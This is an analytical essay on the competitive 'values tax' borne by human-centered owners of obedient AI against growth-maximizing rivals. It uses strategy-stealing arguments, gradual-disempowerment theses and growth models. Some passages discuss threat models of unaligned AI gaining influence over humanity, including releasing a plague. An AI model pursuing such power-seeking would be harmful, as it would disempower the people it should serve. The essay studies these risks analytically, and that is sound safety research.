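# The competitive cost of human-centered values among owners of AI

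## The contest between owners of obedient AI

Most research on the long-run dangers of AI concerns systems that stop obeying their owners. A smaller literature covers the case in which every system does what its owner wants. The owners, whether people, companies or governments, would have different aims and would still compete for money, computing power, territory and political power. If concern for people, law or nature slows an owner down, competition could move resources toward owners who have no such concern. How large this disadvantage is, and whether it is one-time or continuing, are open questions.

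A *human-centered owner* is a person, firm or state that controls AI and cares about people, their rights or their surroundings even when doing so doesn't help it grow. A *growth maximizer* is an owner that wants only to increase its resources and power. It will also treat customers decently when that helps it grow, so decent treatment alone doesn't show that an owner is human-centered. Most real owners fall somewhere between the two.

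### What obedience leaves open

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined obedience in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He uses *intent alignment* to mean that an AI system tries to do what its owner wants. An aligned system can still make mistakes, including moral ones. In his essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an assistant that sets out to buy apples because it believes its user wants them counts as aligned even if the user wanted something else.

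The definition describes a relation between one system and one operator, whatever the operator's character. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that a fully aligned and very powerful AI will work toward bad outcomes if the people it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals, and that if several people have such systems, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which deals with rivalry between states, adds that actors that do not put gaining power first will probably lose influence to those that do. This is plausible, but the claim does not indicate how much influence they would lose.

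In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labor, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, for example, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks human labor will eventually lose to machine labor almost everywhere. Human values need not lose too, since machines could do the guarding while people still choose what to guard. Whether owners with humane values can compete is a separate question, and it remains even after engineers have solved alignment.

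### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors described how people could lose control of their civilization without any revolt by machines. Their thesis of *gradual disempowerment* starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well in part because they needed people. A firm needs workers, so it pays them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it can't neglect them forever. A song or a creed spreads only if people take it up. Kulveit and co-authors argue that as AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for work, decisions, art and even companionship, institutions will need people less, and people will lose the leverage that came with being needed.

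*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the process is "gradual" relative to a sudden takeover, but could still take just a few years. The essay places this problem in "Phase 2", which a civilization reaches only after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse in Phase 1.

The idea that machines will be kind to people because they depend on them goes back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which argues that dependence alone does little. People's habit of restoring aligned systems first after a breakdown could favor aligned AI over many generations of systems, but people have to keep up that habit even though they bear the burden and others share the benefit. A sufficiently autonomous population of AI systems could keep expanding while the human population declined.

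Critics of gradual disempowerment mostly dispute its conclusion that humans will lose power altogether. They argue that if AI is obedient, shareholders, directors and officials will use it to keep their own positions, so power will concentrate in the hands of some humans. A defender of the thesis answered with a small model of two teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same order but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the stronger team survives, Team A will survive but its people will no longer run it. A critic objected to the winner-takes-all rule and asked how much power Team B loses relative to Team A, and whether the loss happens once or continues. This seems a better way to frame the problem, and it shifts the focus from humans competing with machines to competition between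 two kinds of owner.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019, Christiano made a general argument that the second kind of loss, or any loss at all, need not occur. In his version, the rival is an unaligned AI. Suppose it controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then determine about 99% of the long-run future. This hope depends on what he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, that whatever strategy one group uses to gain influence, a similarly sized group with different values can copy it with similar success.

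The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a symmetric two-player game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same winning strategy. Christiano pictures humans' own AI searching for good plans by an equally good method, not humans watching an AI and imitating it a step behind. One commenter objected with the example of a duel in which the slower gunman, already shot, decides to copy the winning strategy of shooting first. The objection fails as a point about imitation, which Christiano doesn't assume, but it does apply where a first strike can end the contest before the larger side knows that there is one.

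The 99% figure is based on a proof by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In the game, each of *n* players chooses an action. The actions, together with some unknown fact about the world, determine each player's share of a fixed total. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1 (hence "unit-sum"). The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares. A coalition is any set of players who choose their actions together.

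Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. For Christiano's example, set *k* = 100:

1. The opponents make up 1% of the players and follow some strategy, possibly a randomized one.
2. The majority divides itself into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition.
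3. Each group independently follows the opponents' strategy.
4. There are now 100 groups of equal size that behave alike, so by symmetry all of them expect the same share.
5. Since the shares add up to 1, that share is at most 1/100. The opponents can expect no more than 1%, and the majority gets the remaining 99% or more.

The 99 groups don't need to communicate secretly, which helps them because a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the majority must know its opponents' strategy before it can copy it. Copying is also harder outside the model. The best way to gather resources depends on a group's situation, so an "action" has to mean something like a method for turning one's own situation into a plan. Taylor says it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from someone else's behavior.

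The protection is weak for smaller coalitions. A commenter on Taylor's proof noted that a coalition just short of two thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half of the total. A minority has no general guarantee. Taylor constructs a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular action split the whole prize. A majority picks one of many actions at random and all its members choose it, while the outsiders have to guess which one it was. With enough actions, the majority takes nearly the whole prize.

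Christiano's version also depends on the influence being flexible. *Flexible influence* is money, compute, territory or power that the holder can decide how to use later. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so a plan that commits them early is of little use to them. An AI that wants paperclips can build factories, earn money and buy land. Humans can do the same and keep the proceeds for their own purposes, with no reason to make paperclips. Christiano admits that some strategies can't be copied this way. A parliament with obscure procedures might favor one set of values through maneuvers that holders of other values can't repeat. A majority can also copy a minority's strategy of working mainly with people who share its values, but the minority can't copy that strategy from the majority.

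### From unaligned AI to growth maximizers

Christiano and Taylor were concerned with AI systems whose goals differ from human ones, but their argument can be extended to owners of obedient AI. The proof still holds if a growth maximizer replaces the unaligned AI and human-centered owners replace the 99 groups, because the players in Taylor's game can be anybody.

When all sides have obedient AI, alignment has not failed, which removes what Christiano considered the most important way for his assumption to break down. Threats are also more even, because an unaligned AI might survive a plague it released, while a human growth maximizer, or a firm that still employs people, has more reason to hesitate. However, the 99% majority was only a supposition. Nobody knows what share of AI's future owners will be growth maximizers, and human-centered owners have no guarantee under Taylor's theorem if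 they are a minority.

Carlsmith compares an extreme growth maximizer to a locust. A paperclip maximizer gathers resources to use them, so it has a reason to agree with its rivals that nobody should burn a galaxy for a slightly faster trip to the next one. A locust wants only to expand and consume, so it has no reason to make such an agreement. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes two problems. In an ordinary arms race, all sides end up worse off than they need to be, and all would gain from a workable deal. When the strategy-stealing assumption fails, one set of values loses ground to another, and the winner doesn't want to stop.

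### How far the assumption holds

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and concluded that it isn't strictly true. He still thought it a "good enough approximation" to act on, and a sensible default from which to study the exceptions. Some readers thought the same list showed that the assumption is mostly false. They and Christiano disagree partly about what a default is for. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime critic of the idea, has a more specific objection. Taylor's proof requires a zero-sum or unit-sum game, where the total is fixed and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Dai thinks that the world in general, and technological races in particular, plainly don't work that way.

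He illustrates this with a game between A and B, in which at most one of them can win.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

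We can solve the game by working backwards from B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth 0, so B will press. A can foresee this. If A passes, B presses and A can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A presses, A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering gives A a certain 2, so A surrenders and B wins without pressing the button.

A had the first move and an identical weapon, but it lost because, unlike B, it cared what happened in a world it didn't control. If the only change to the table were that A also valued a win by B at 0, A's best move would be to press, and it would win 60% of the time. An agreement to avoid waste would not have helped, since neither side ran the risk in the end.

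Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the fixed total is a fair approximation once alignment is solved, at least for those who care mainly about resources in the very long run. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as physical accidents that destroy everything. Dai doubts the approximation because competitors may use up resources to seize more. In his toy model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which is divided in proportion to the resources each uses up. Each player's best choice is to use up 0.25 of a galaxy, so each ends with 0.75 instead of the 1 they would have had if neither had used up anything.

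Both players waste resources equally, so they remain equals. Suppose instead that one of them is a locust that places no value on what it leaves behind and burns its entire half. The other player's best reply is then to burn about 0.21, which wins it only 29% of the new galaxy. Greenblatt suspects that the real disadvantage is smaller, since a small fraction of a galaxy's resources may be enough to send probes at close to the maximum speed, and burning more would gain almost nothing. Neither he nor Dai claims to have settled the point.

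Unlike Dai's examples, the last of Christiano's eleven failures doesn't depend on a threat of ruin or a prize that rewards waste. People care about many things besides their influence over the long-run future, so they spend resources on those things and turn down ruthless ways of expanding. Christiano expected this to give people without those other concerns a one-time advantage, and he noted that a majority can often simply stop a minority. But perfectly obedient AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because it carries out its owner's wishes, and owners who want things other than influence may gain less of it.

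## What a values tax is, and its three kinds

An owner's *values tax* is the share of flexible influence it gives up because of what it values. We can measure it by comparing a growth maximizer with a human-centered owner that differs only in what it wants. Both start with the same money, computing power and territory, face the same laws and customers, and have equally good AI systems. If, after ten years, the growth maximizer has 200 units of flexible influence and the human-centered owner has 180, the human-centered owner has given up 20 units, so its values tax is 10%. In general, if the growth maximizer has *G* at some date and the human-centered owner has *H*, the tax up to that date is 1 − *H*/*G*.

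The owner may consider the 20 units well spent if they went to hospitals, preferring 180 units with the hospitals to 200 without. The tax measures only the loss of influence, because influence determines who can still pay for hospitals later. Its size also depends on when it is measured, since a tax of 10% after ten years may stay at 10% or keep growing.

The growth maximizer is a benchmark, and an owner's actual rivals may be less ruthless. In the discussion after his 2025 talk, Carlsmith admitted that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick whichever rival does best against good values. A rival that also refuses to steal gains nothing from an owner's refusal to steal. If every owner has the same 10% values tax, nobody's *influence share*, meaning its fraction of all flexible influence, changes. Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness has a single scale. Just as a shark beats a gorilla in water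 but loses to it on land, a refusal to lie may hurt an owner a lot in espionage and very little in growing wheat.

### How it differs from the alignment tax

The EA Forum defines the older term *alignment tax* as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned. Researchers usually measure it on the AI model itself. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's score on general tests after safety training from its score before. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sets a safety target and measures how much capability the model loses in reaching it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of implementing a method. It reports that its own method, which adds synthetic text to the ordinary training data, causes only a marginal loss of general capability.

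A growth maximizer faces an alignment tax too, because it also needs AI that does what it wants. But it might not face all of the tax that these formulas measure, because safety training commonly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a growth maximizer would have no use for some of those refusals. The measured tax can therefore combine the burden of making a model obedient with the burden of giving it particular values.

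Carlsmith distinguishes the cost of pointing AI at a goal from the cost imposed by the goal's content. In his example of parents who hire a security guard, the parents first have to find a guard who follows instructions. Then they may lose something because of the instructions themselves, for instance if they forbid the guard to hurt anyone who merely looks suspicious. Better training of guards reduces only the first cost. Carlsmith calls both costs alignment taxes, but separate names are clearer. Better AI could still lower the second cost, the values tax, in some cases by finding a permitted plan that works almost as well as the forbidden one.

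Carlsmith also suggests that it may be easier to get AI to pursue clicks than goodness, because clicks are easier to count. This disadvantage is harder to classify because it is an alignment tax that is larger for some values than for others. The assumption of equally good AI excludes it, but a real human-centered owner might face it in addition to its values tax.

### Decent conduct that already pays

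Economists who study corporate social responsibility also have to decide what counts as a sacrifice. In *CSR through an Economic Lens*, Stavins (2008) adopts the legal scholar Einer Elhauge's definition, "sacrificing profits in the social interest". A firm that cuts pollution to save fuel has sacrificed no profit. Similarly, a growth maximizer behaves decently when that helps it grow, so the values tax includes only decent conduct that goes beyond this.

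Suppose a factory could save $1 million by dumping waste illegally, but would lose $3 million in fines and customers if it were caught. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so even a growth maximizer obeys the law, and a law-abiding owner pays no values tax. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is only $600,000, so the growth maximizer dumps the waste and the law-abiding owner forgoes an expected $400,000. The tax appears because policing is weaker, even though neither owner's values have changed.

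People disagree about how much decency helps a competitor. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop (2025), argued that competition itself produced much of human kindness and fairness, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other. He said this requires parties who have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and aren't too good at calculation. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which stealing would benefit them. A sufficiently capable AI might keep calculating when to defect, though Millidge allowed that the answer might be "never". He also thought that AI systems might monitor one another so well that cheating became impossible. The values tax on ordinary honesty could therefore rise or fall a great deal even if honest owners' values stayed the same.

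Customers can also pay for good conduct. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) conclude that intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their results, but that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. In *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, Ponthière and Stevens (2024) reply that competition tends to drive out highly ethical suppliers. The two pairs disagree about markets as a whole, but both expect the most ethical suppliers to come under pressure. Those suppliers are the most likely to do more than their customers will pay for.

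### Spending, prohibitions and approval

Values can slow an owner's growth in three ways. A *consumption value* leads the owner to spend resources on something other than growth, such as people's welfare. A *side constraint* forbids certain means, such as theft, however much the owner would gain from them. An *oversight requirement* is a rule that people must approve or understand what their AI does. A firm with such a rule may miss a profitable deal while waiting for a committee to meet, even if nobody on the committee would have objected. Some oversight, like some honesty, helps the owner grow. A growth maximizer also checks its AI's work when mistakes are expensive, so only the checking beyond that is a tax.

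The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B, who is innocent. Nozick holds that A may not kill B, although A would have to if A's goal were to minimize the number of murders. Pomona College course notes apply the same idea to a sheriff who may not kill an innocent person to save others. The sheriff may save them by permissible means, but no side constraint requires him to.

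This matters for competition because a goal of minimizing wrongs permits ruthless plans. An owner that wants as little theft in the world as possible could steal its way to power and then set up an effective police force. An owner with a side constraint against stealing can't do this, but the constraint alone doesn't oblige it to spend anything on police.

Nozick's account also includes a weaker kind of right. In one chapter he allows some violations of people's rights without their consent, provided that the violator fully compensates them. Lawyers call this protection by a *liability rule*, as opposed to a *property rule*, under which the holder can refuse. Suppose an owner wants to run a power line across a village. Under a liability rule, respecting the villagers' rights costs the owner at most the compensation. Under a property rule, one villager's refusal could stop the project or force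 the owner to pay for a long detour. The liability rule turns the constraint into an expense, except where no compensation is possible, as with killing. Nozick later returned to the stronger rule, and he left open whether one may override rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Accepting this exception would limit how much an owner could lose through its constraints, though its rivals would have an incentive to argue about what counts as a catastrophe.

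### The price of a constraint

Some constraints have a precise price, which is the gain from relaxing them slightly. Economists call this a shadow price. Suppose a factory earns 20*w* − *w*² when it draws *w* units of water a day from a river. Its earnings peak at 100, when it draws 10 units. To protect the river, its owner limits how much it may draw. If the limit is below 10 units, relaxing it slightly earns the factory 20 − 2*w* per extra unit.

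| Limit | Water drawn | Earnings | Earnings forgone | Price of the limit, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

A limit of 12 costs the factory nothing, because its most profitable plan already complies. Halving the factory's water use costs only a quarter of its earnings, because the owner gives up the least valuable uses first. A moderate constraint can cost much less than a strict one. This depends on diminishing returns, and doesn't apply to a contest in which the owner with the best plan wins everything.

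New technology can raise or lower the price even when the owner's concern for the river stays the same. If recycling halves the water the factory needs, to 5 units, the limit of 8 costs it nothing. If a new product raises its earnings to 30*w* − *w*², the factory would ideally draw 15 units and earn 225. At the limit of 8 it earns 176, so it forgoes 49, or about 22%, up from 4%.

The price can also mislead. Nobody can slightly relax a ban on murder, so we have to compare the best plan that obeys such a ban with the best plan available without it. Constraints can also overlap. If the most profitable plan requires both fraud and theft, an owner that forbids both would gain nothing by dropping either ban alone. Each ban then seems free, although together they rule out the most profitable plan.

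### Why spending can wait

The strategy-stealing assumption suits owners with consumption values, because they can gather resources first and satisfy those values after the contest. Carlsmith suggested that the assumption comes from a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges actions by their results, and that it looks less obvious to people with different values.

An owner can't put off a side constraint in this way. An owner that plans to build parks in fifty years can invest the money until then, but an owner with a rule against stealing breaks it if it steals during those fifty years. The rule applies every time the owner chooses a plan, as does a requirement that people approve each plan, though on most occasions the owner may lose nothing by complying. Some spending can't wait either, such as food for people who are hungry now.

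### Four hard cases

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant runs its reactors at 80% of the pressure they could bear. A growth maximizer would also leave a margin, because an explosion would destroy its own property. If it would run them at 90%, only the difference between 80% and 90% counts toward the values tax, and only if both owners agree about the risk. An owner that runs at 80% because it overestimates the danger has made a mistake, which equally good AI should correct. If the owner would accept a little more risk to the neighbors when the extra margin became more expensive, the margin is a consumption value, because the owner is buying safety for them. If it wouldn't accept more risk at any price, the margin is a side constraint.

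A promise is usually a side constraint that the owner chose to take on. A firm might promise a town to keep a factory open for twenty years in return for cheap land. A growth maximizer would make the same promise and keep it until closing the factory became worth the damage to its reputation. The human-centered owner's tax begins only at that point, because it still keeps the promise. If it thinks it may close the factory after compensating the town, the tax is at most the compensation. The town can also release it from the promise. Good AI would help the owner foresee some of the expense and promise less.

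Setting aside a nature reserve is a consumption value that uses land instead of money. It is hard to postpone, because an owner who clears a forest now can't buy it back later if its species are extinct. How the owner states its aim also matters, because a reserve of 1,000 hectares becomes a smaller share of the owner's land as it expands, while a rule against clearing any old forest also applies to all the land it acquires.

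An owner that refuses to build a weapon may suffer no disadvantage for decades and then lose everything in one war. How much it loses depends almost entirely on what its rivals build. The refusal is a side constraint if the owner objects to taking part in building such a weapon. An owner that objects to the weapon's existence might build one itself to deter or disarm its rivals. An owner that would build the weapon, but only if a person approved each use, has an oversight requirement, and its disadvantage depends on how quickly that person must decide.

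### Races that every side would rather end

Owners can also lose resources in a race that involves no values tax. Suppose two owners have 100 units each, and each spends 20 on weapons because the other does. Each ends with 80 units but still holds half of the total. Two growth maximizers would have done the same. Carlsmith calls such races negative-sum and expects better technology to make it easier for the parties to commit to ending them.

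Now suppose neither owner buys weapons, but one uses forced labor to grow from 100 to 120 units while the other refuses and grows only to 110. The refusal reduces the second owner's influence share from 50% to about 48%. The second owner would gladly sign a ban on forced labor that bound them both, but its rival has no such reason to sign, because the ban would take away its advantage.

The same behavior can be part of a negative-sum race or can impose a values tax. If two AI companies skip safety tests because each fears falling behind, and both would prefer a rule that made everyone test, they are in a negative-sum race. If one of them doesn't care about harm to outsiders and is glad to save the money, the other incurs a values tax whenever it tests more than is profitable. In a negative-sum race, one side's restraint may persuade the other to follow. But Carlsmith compares restraint toward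 a rival that wants the race for its own sake to cooperating with a program that always defects.

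## One-time loss or widening gap

Two owners can each have a values tax of 10% today and very different prospects. The first lost a tenth of its resources once, perhaps by paying to move a village out of a flood zone, and has grown as fast as its rival ever since. This is a *level effect*, which lowers an owner's resources by a fixed factor. The second grows a little more slowly than its rival every year and has fallen 10% behind so far. Its gap will keep widening as long as its growth is slower, which makes its loss a *growth effect*.

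### How influence shares move

If the human-centered owner again has *H* and the growth maximizer *G*, the human-centered owner's influence share is *H*/(*H* + *G*), but the ratio *H*/*G* is easier to work with. If both sides grow by the same percentage, the ratio stays where it is, and so do the shares. If the human-centered owner grows at a rate *h* and its rival at a rate *g*, both compounding continuously, then after *t* years

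*H*/*G* = (*H*₀/*G*₀) × e^(−(*g* − *h*)*t*),

where *H*₀ and *G*₀ are the starting amounts.

Christiano's case, in which humans hold 99 units and a rival holds 1, can illustrate a level effect. Suppose humans invest only a tenth of their resources in long-run influence and spend the rest on other things. They then compete with 9.9 units against the rival's 1, so the rival's share of influence rises from 1% to 1/10.9, or about 9%, and humans hold the other 91%. If both sides grow equally fast from then on, these shares stay the same.

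Christiano thought such a loss left the basic logic of strategy-stealing intact. Wei Dai replied that people could still lose much of the value of the future. His objection is stronger when the majority is smaller. If humans start with 60 units against 40 and spend the same nine tenths, they compete with 6 against 40 and hold only 13% of the combined total.

With a growth effect, the humans again start with 99 and the rival with 1, but the humans grow one percentage point a year more slowly. The two sides are equal after *t* years, when e^(0.01*t*) = 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes 4.6/0.01, or about 460 years. With a gap of ten points, it takes about 46 years. After another 460 years (or 46), the humans are down to 1%.

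The decline is hard to see at first. Each year the human-centered share falls by roughly the growth gap multiplied by both sides' shares. With a one-point gap, it falls by 0.01 percentage points a year at the start and 0.25 points a year around parity. After a century, the rival's share is still only 2.7%.

### Doublings matter more than years

A gap of one percentage point a year matters much more in an economy that grows by 2% a year than in one that doubles every year, so it is often more useful to measure the fraction of its growth rate that an owner gives up. If the owner gives up a fraction *c*, then while its rival doubles *n* times, it doubles only (1 − *c*)*n* times, and the rival gains on it by a factor of 2^(*cn*), however many years that takes.

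Energy gives a rough idea of how many doublings are available. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶, which is 19 trillion times as much, or roughly 44 doublings. Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A factor of a billion is about 30 doublings, so most of the 44 would have to happen away from Earth.

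Suppose that humans again start with 99% and that their values cut their growth rate by 5%.

1. While the rival doubles 44 times, the humans double 0.95 × 44 = 41.8 times.
2. They are 2.2 doublings short, and 2^2.2 is about 4.6.
3. The ratio of rival to humans therefore moves from 1:99 to 4.6:99.
4. The rival's share is 4.6/103.6, or about 4.4%.

| Cut in growth rate | Doublings lost, out of 44 | Rival's relative gain | Rival's final share, starting from 1% |
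|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 1.4 times | 1.4% |
| 5% | 2.2 | 4.6 times | 4.4% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 21 times | 18% |
| 15% | 6.6 | 97 times | 49% |
| 20% | 8.8 | 446 times | 82% |

A large majority can evidently withstand a small cut in growth, but not a 15% cut, for as long as the solar system remains a source of growth. The starting share also matters a great deal, because a 5% cut would take little influence from a 99% majority but would reduce an owner with half of all influence to 18%.

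Output has recently doubled about every 30 years, according to Davidson. At that pace 44 doublings take 1,320 years, and at one doubling a year they take 44. The table applies at both speeds only if losses scale with growth. For example, an owner that gives away 5% of its yearly profit loses 5% of its growth at any speed. An owner that gives away 1% of its *wealth* each year loses one percentage point of annual growth at any speed, so it loses less ground per doubling when growth is fast. Over 44 doublings, its rival's share would rise from 1% to only 1.5% at one doubling a year, but to more than 99.9% at one every 30 years.

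When a company has limited time to get ahead, even slightly slower growth can decide whether it succeeds. Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive capital. He assumes, generously, that the company starts with $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI. If its machinery doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion and overtakes the rest of the world. If its values lowered its growth rate by 5%, it would manage only 8.55 doublings and fall short, at $375 trillion. Davidson would bet against machinery doubling that quickly right after human-level AI arrives, though he later came to think it more plausible.

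### While production still needs workers

The analysis so far takes growth rates as given. But an owner's values usually make it somewhat less productive, for example by leading it to use a safer but slower process. We need a model of growth to tell whether a constant loss of productivity has a level effect or a growth effect.

The standard starting point is the economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. It can be applied here by treating each owner as a separate economy with a fixed number of workers. Output is *Y* = *AK*^α, where *A* is productivity, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and α is the share of income that goes to capital rather than wages. Because α is below 1, each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

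1. The owner invests a fraction *s* of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year.
2. Capital stops growing when new investment only replaces what wears out, so *sAK*^α = δ*K*.
3. Dividing by *K*^α gives *K*^(1−α) = *sA*/δ, so *K* = (*sA*/δ)^(1/(1−α)).
4. If productivity falls to 0.9*A*, capital therefore settles at 0.9^(1/(1−α)) of its former level. Output falls by the same factor, since at this point it equals δ*K*/*s*.

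The loss is larger than 10%, because an owner that produces less also invests less and ends up with fewer machines. But diminishing returns eventually stop the gap from widening. If technology improves at the same pace for everyone, both owners grow and the ratio between them stays the same.

| Capital's share of income (α) | Exponent, 1/(1 − α) | Final loss from a 10% cut in productivity |
|---|---|---|
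| 0.30 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 0.44 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 88% |

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's share in rich countries at 20 to 40% historically, and at up to 44% recently in American business outside farming. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) starts from the corresponding official figure for labor's share, 56% in 2024. Today's economy is therefore in the first two rows of the table.

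AI would move it down the table by doing work that people now do for wages. In the rapid-adoption scenario of *Abundant Intelligence*, labor's share falls by 20 to 40%. If these are percentages of the current share, not percentage points, the exponent rises to between 2.2 and 3. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), capital's share rises from 0.3 toward an upper limit as AI spreads. If that limit is below 1, a constant loss of productivity remains a level effect, though possibly a very large one.

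The adjustment also takes longer when capital's share, α, is higher. Near the resting point, the remaining distance to it shrinks at a rate of (1 − α)δ a year, where δ is the fraction of capital that wears out annually. If δ is 6%, half of the adjustment takes about 16 years when capital's share is 0.3 and about 115 years when it is 0.9. With a share of 0.9, an owner would find it hard to tell a level effect from a growth effect for about a century.

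Solow's model doesn't explain where better technology comes from, so it doesn't settle whether values that reduce research would also reduce growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds a research sector to a Solow-type model. In the case where ideas get harder to find, population growth drives long-run growth, while saving and research effort mainly determine levels. An owner that did less research because of its values would then end up poorer by a fixed factor. The model can also produce cycles, in which a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas so hard to find that innovation slumps and later overshoots. A gap measured over a few years might therefore be a poor guide to the long run.

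### When capital can produce alone

As capital's share approaches 1, the exponent 1/(1 − α) grows without limit and the calculation breaks down. When the share equals 1, capital has no diminishing returns. Output is *Y* = *AK*, known as an AK economy, and capital grows at the rate *sA* − δ forever. Because productivity is part of this growth rate, a constant loss of productivity has a growth effect, lowering the growth rate for as long as the loss lasts.

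The cut in growth is also proportionally larger than the cut in productivity. Suppose a growth maximizer's yearly investment equals 20% of its capital and 10% of its capital wears out each year, so it grows by 10% a year. A human-centered owner that saves the same fraction but is 10% less productive can invest only 18%, so it grows by 8%. Its growth is therefore 20% lower, which over 44 doublings is enough to raise a growth-maximizing rival's share from 1% to 82%.

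Equipment that loses value quickly makes this worse. Trammell cites an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year, while the old rule of thumb for capital in general was 5 to 10%. At a 30% loss, an owner must invest an amount equal to 40% of its capital each year to grow by 10%. If it became a tenth less productive, it could invest only 36%, and its growth would fall to 6%.

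The effect of saving changes in the same way. In a Solow economy, an owner that saves less ends up with a lower level of wealth, while in an AK economy its wealth grows more slowly permanently, which favors patient owners. Similarly, Trammell argues that taxes on capital would slow growth far more after full automation than they do now.

He also gives reasons to think that the world hasn't reached this stage. If capital could already produce alone, each technical advance would permanently raise the growth rate, and the leading economies would have accelerated. Instead, they have grown fairly steadily for centuries. Most inventions also save labor rather than capital, which suggests that labor is still the bottleneck. But an economy may reach this stage even in a model that doesn't assume it from the start. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), workers and machines can complement each other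 at any given level of automation. As data and capital accumulate, however, machines take over more tasks, until labor hardly matters and the economy behaves approximately like an AK economy.

This seems to me the most important change for human-centered owners, because their position can get much worse even if their values stay the same. Today, a rule that lowers a firm's productivity by 10% reduces its resources by 14 to 17%. After full automation, the same rule could reduce them by nearly 100%.

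### When growth itself speeds up

Growth could also speed up as an economy gets bigger. Advanced AI would let owners turn output into more labor, which produces more output, and so on. Davidson models this as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two owners have 100 units each, and one makes a single sacrifice of 10 units. With *k* = 0.0002, the owner with 100 units at first grows by 2% a year and the one with 90 by 1.8%.

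| Year | Larger owner | Smaller owner | Smaller owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 25 | 200 | 164 | 45% |
| 40 | 500 | 321 | 39% |
| 45 | 1,000 | 474 | 32% |
| 49 | 5,000 | 763 | 13% |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the smaller owner would have kept its 47% share. Here, the gap left by a one-time loss widens without any further loss. The growth formula can be written as 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₀ − *kt*, so both owners' values of 1/*Y* fall at the same speed and the difference between them stays at 1/90 − 1/100, or 1/900. As the larger owner's output heads toward infinity in year 50, the smaller owner's reaches only 900. Infinite output is impossible, but the gap widens well before that point, growing from 10% to 53% by the time the larger owner's output has increased tenfold.

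By the same mathematics, a majority that acts as one economy would keep its lead. In Christiano's case, humans who had spent nine tenths of their resources would still have 9.9 units against 1. They would grow faster than the rival, and its 9% share would shrink toward zero. Even if their values permanently lowered *k* by 5%, they would still pull ahead as long as they held a little over 51% of the total. But 99 separate owners with one unit each would be no larger than the rival, and with the same handicap each of them would lose to it.

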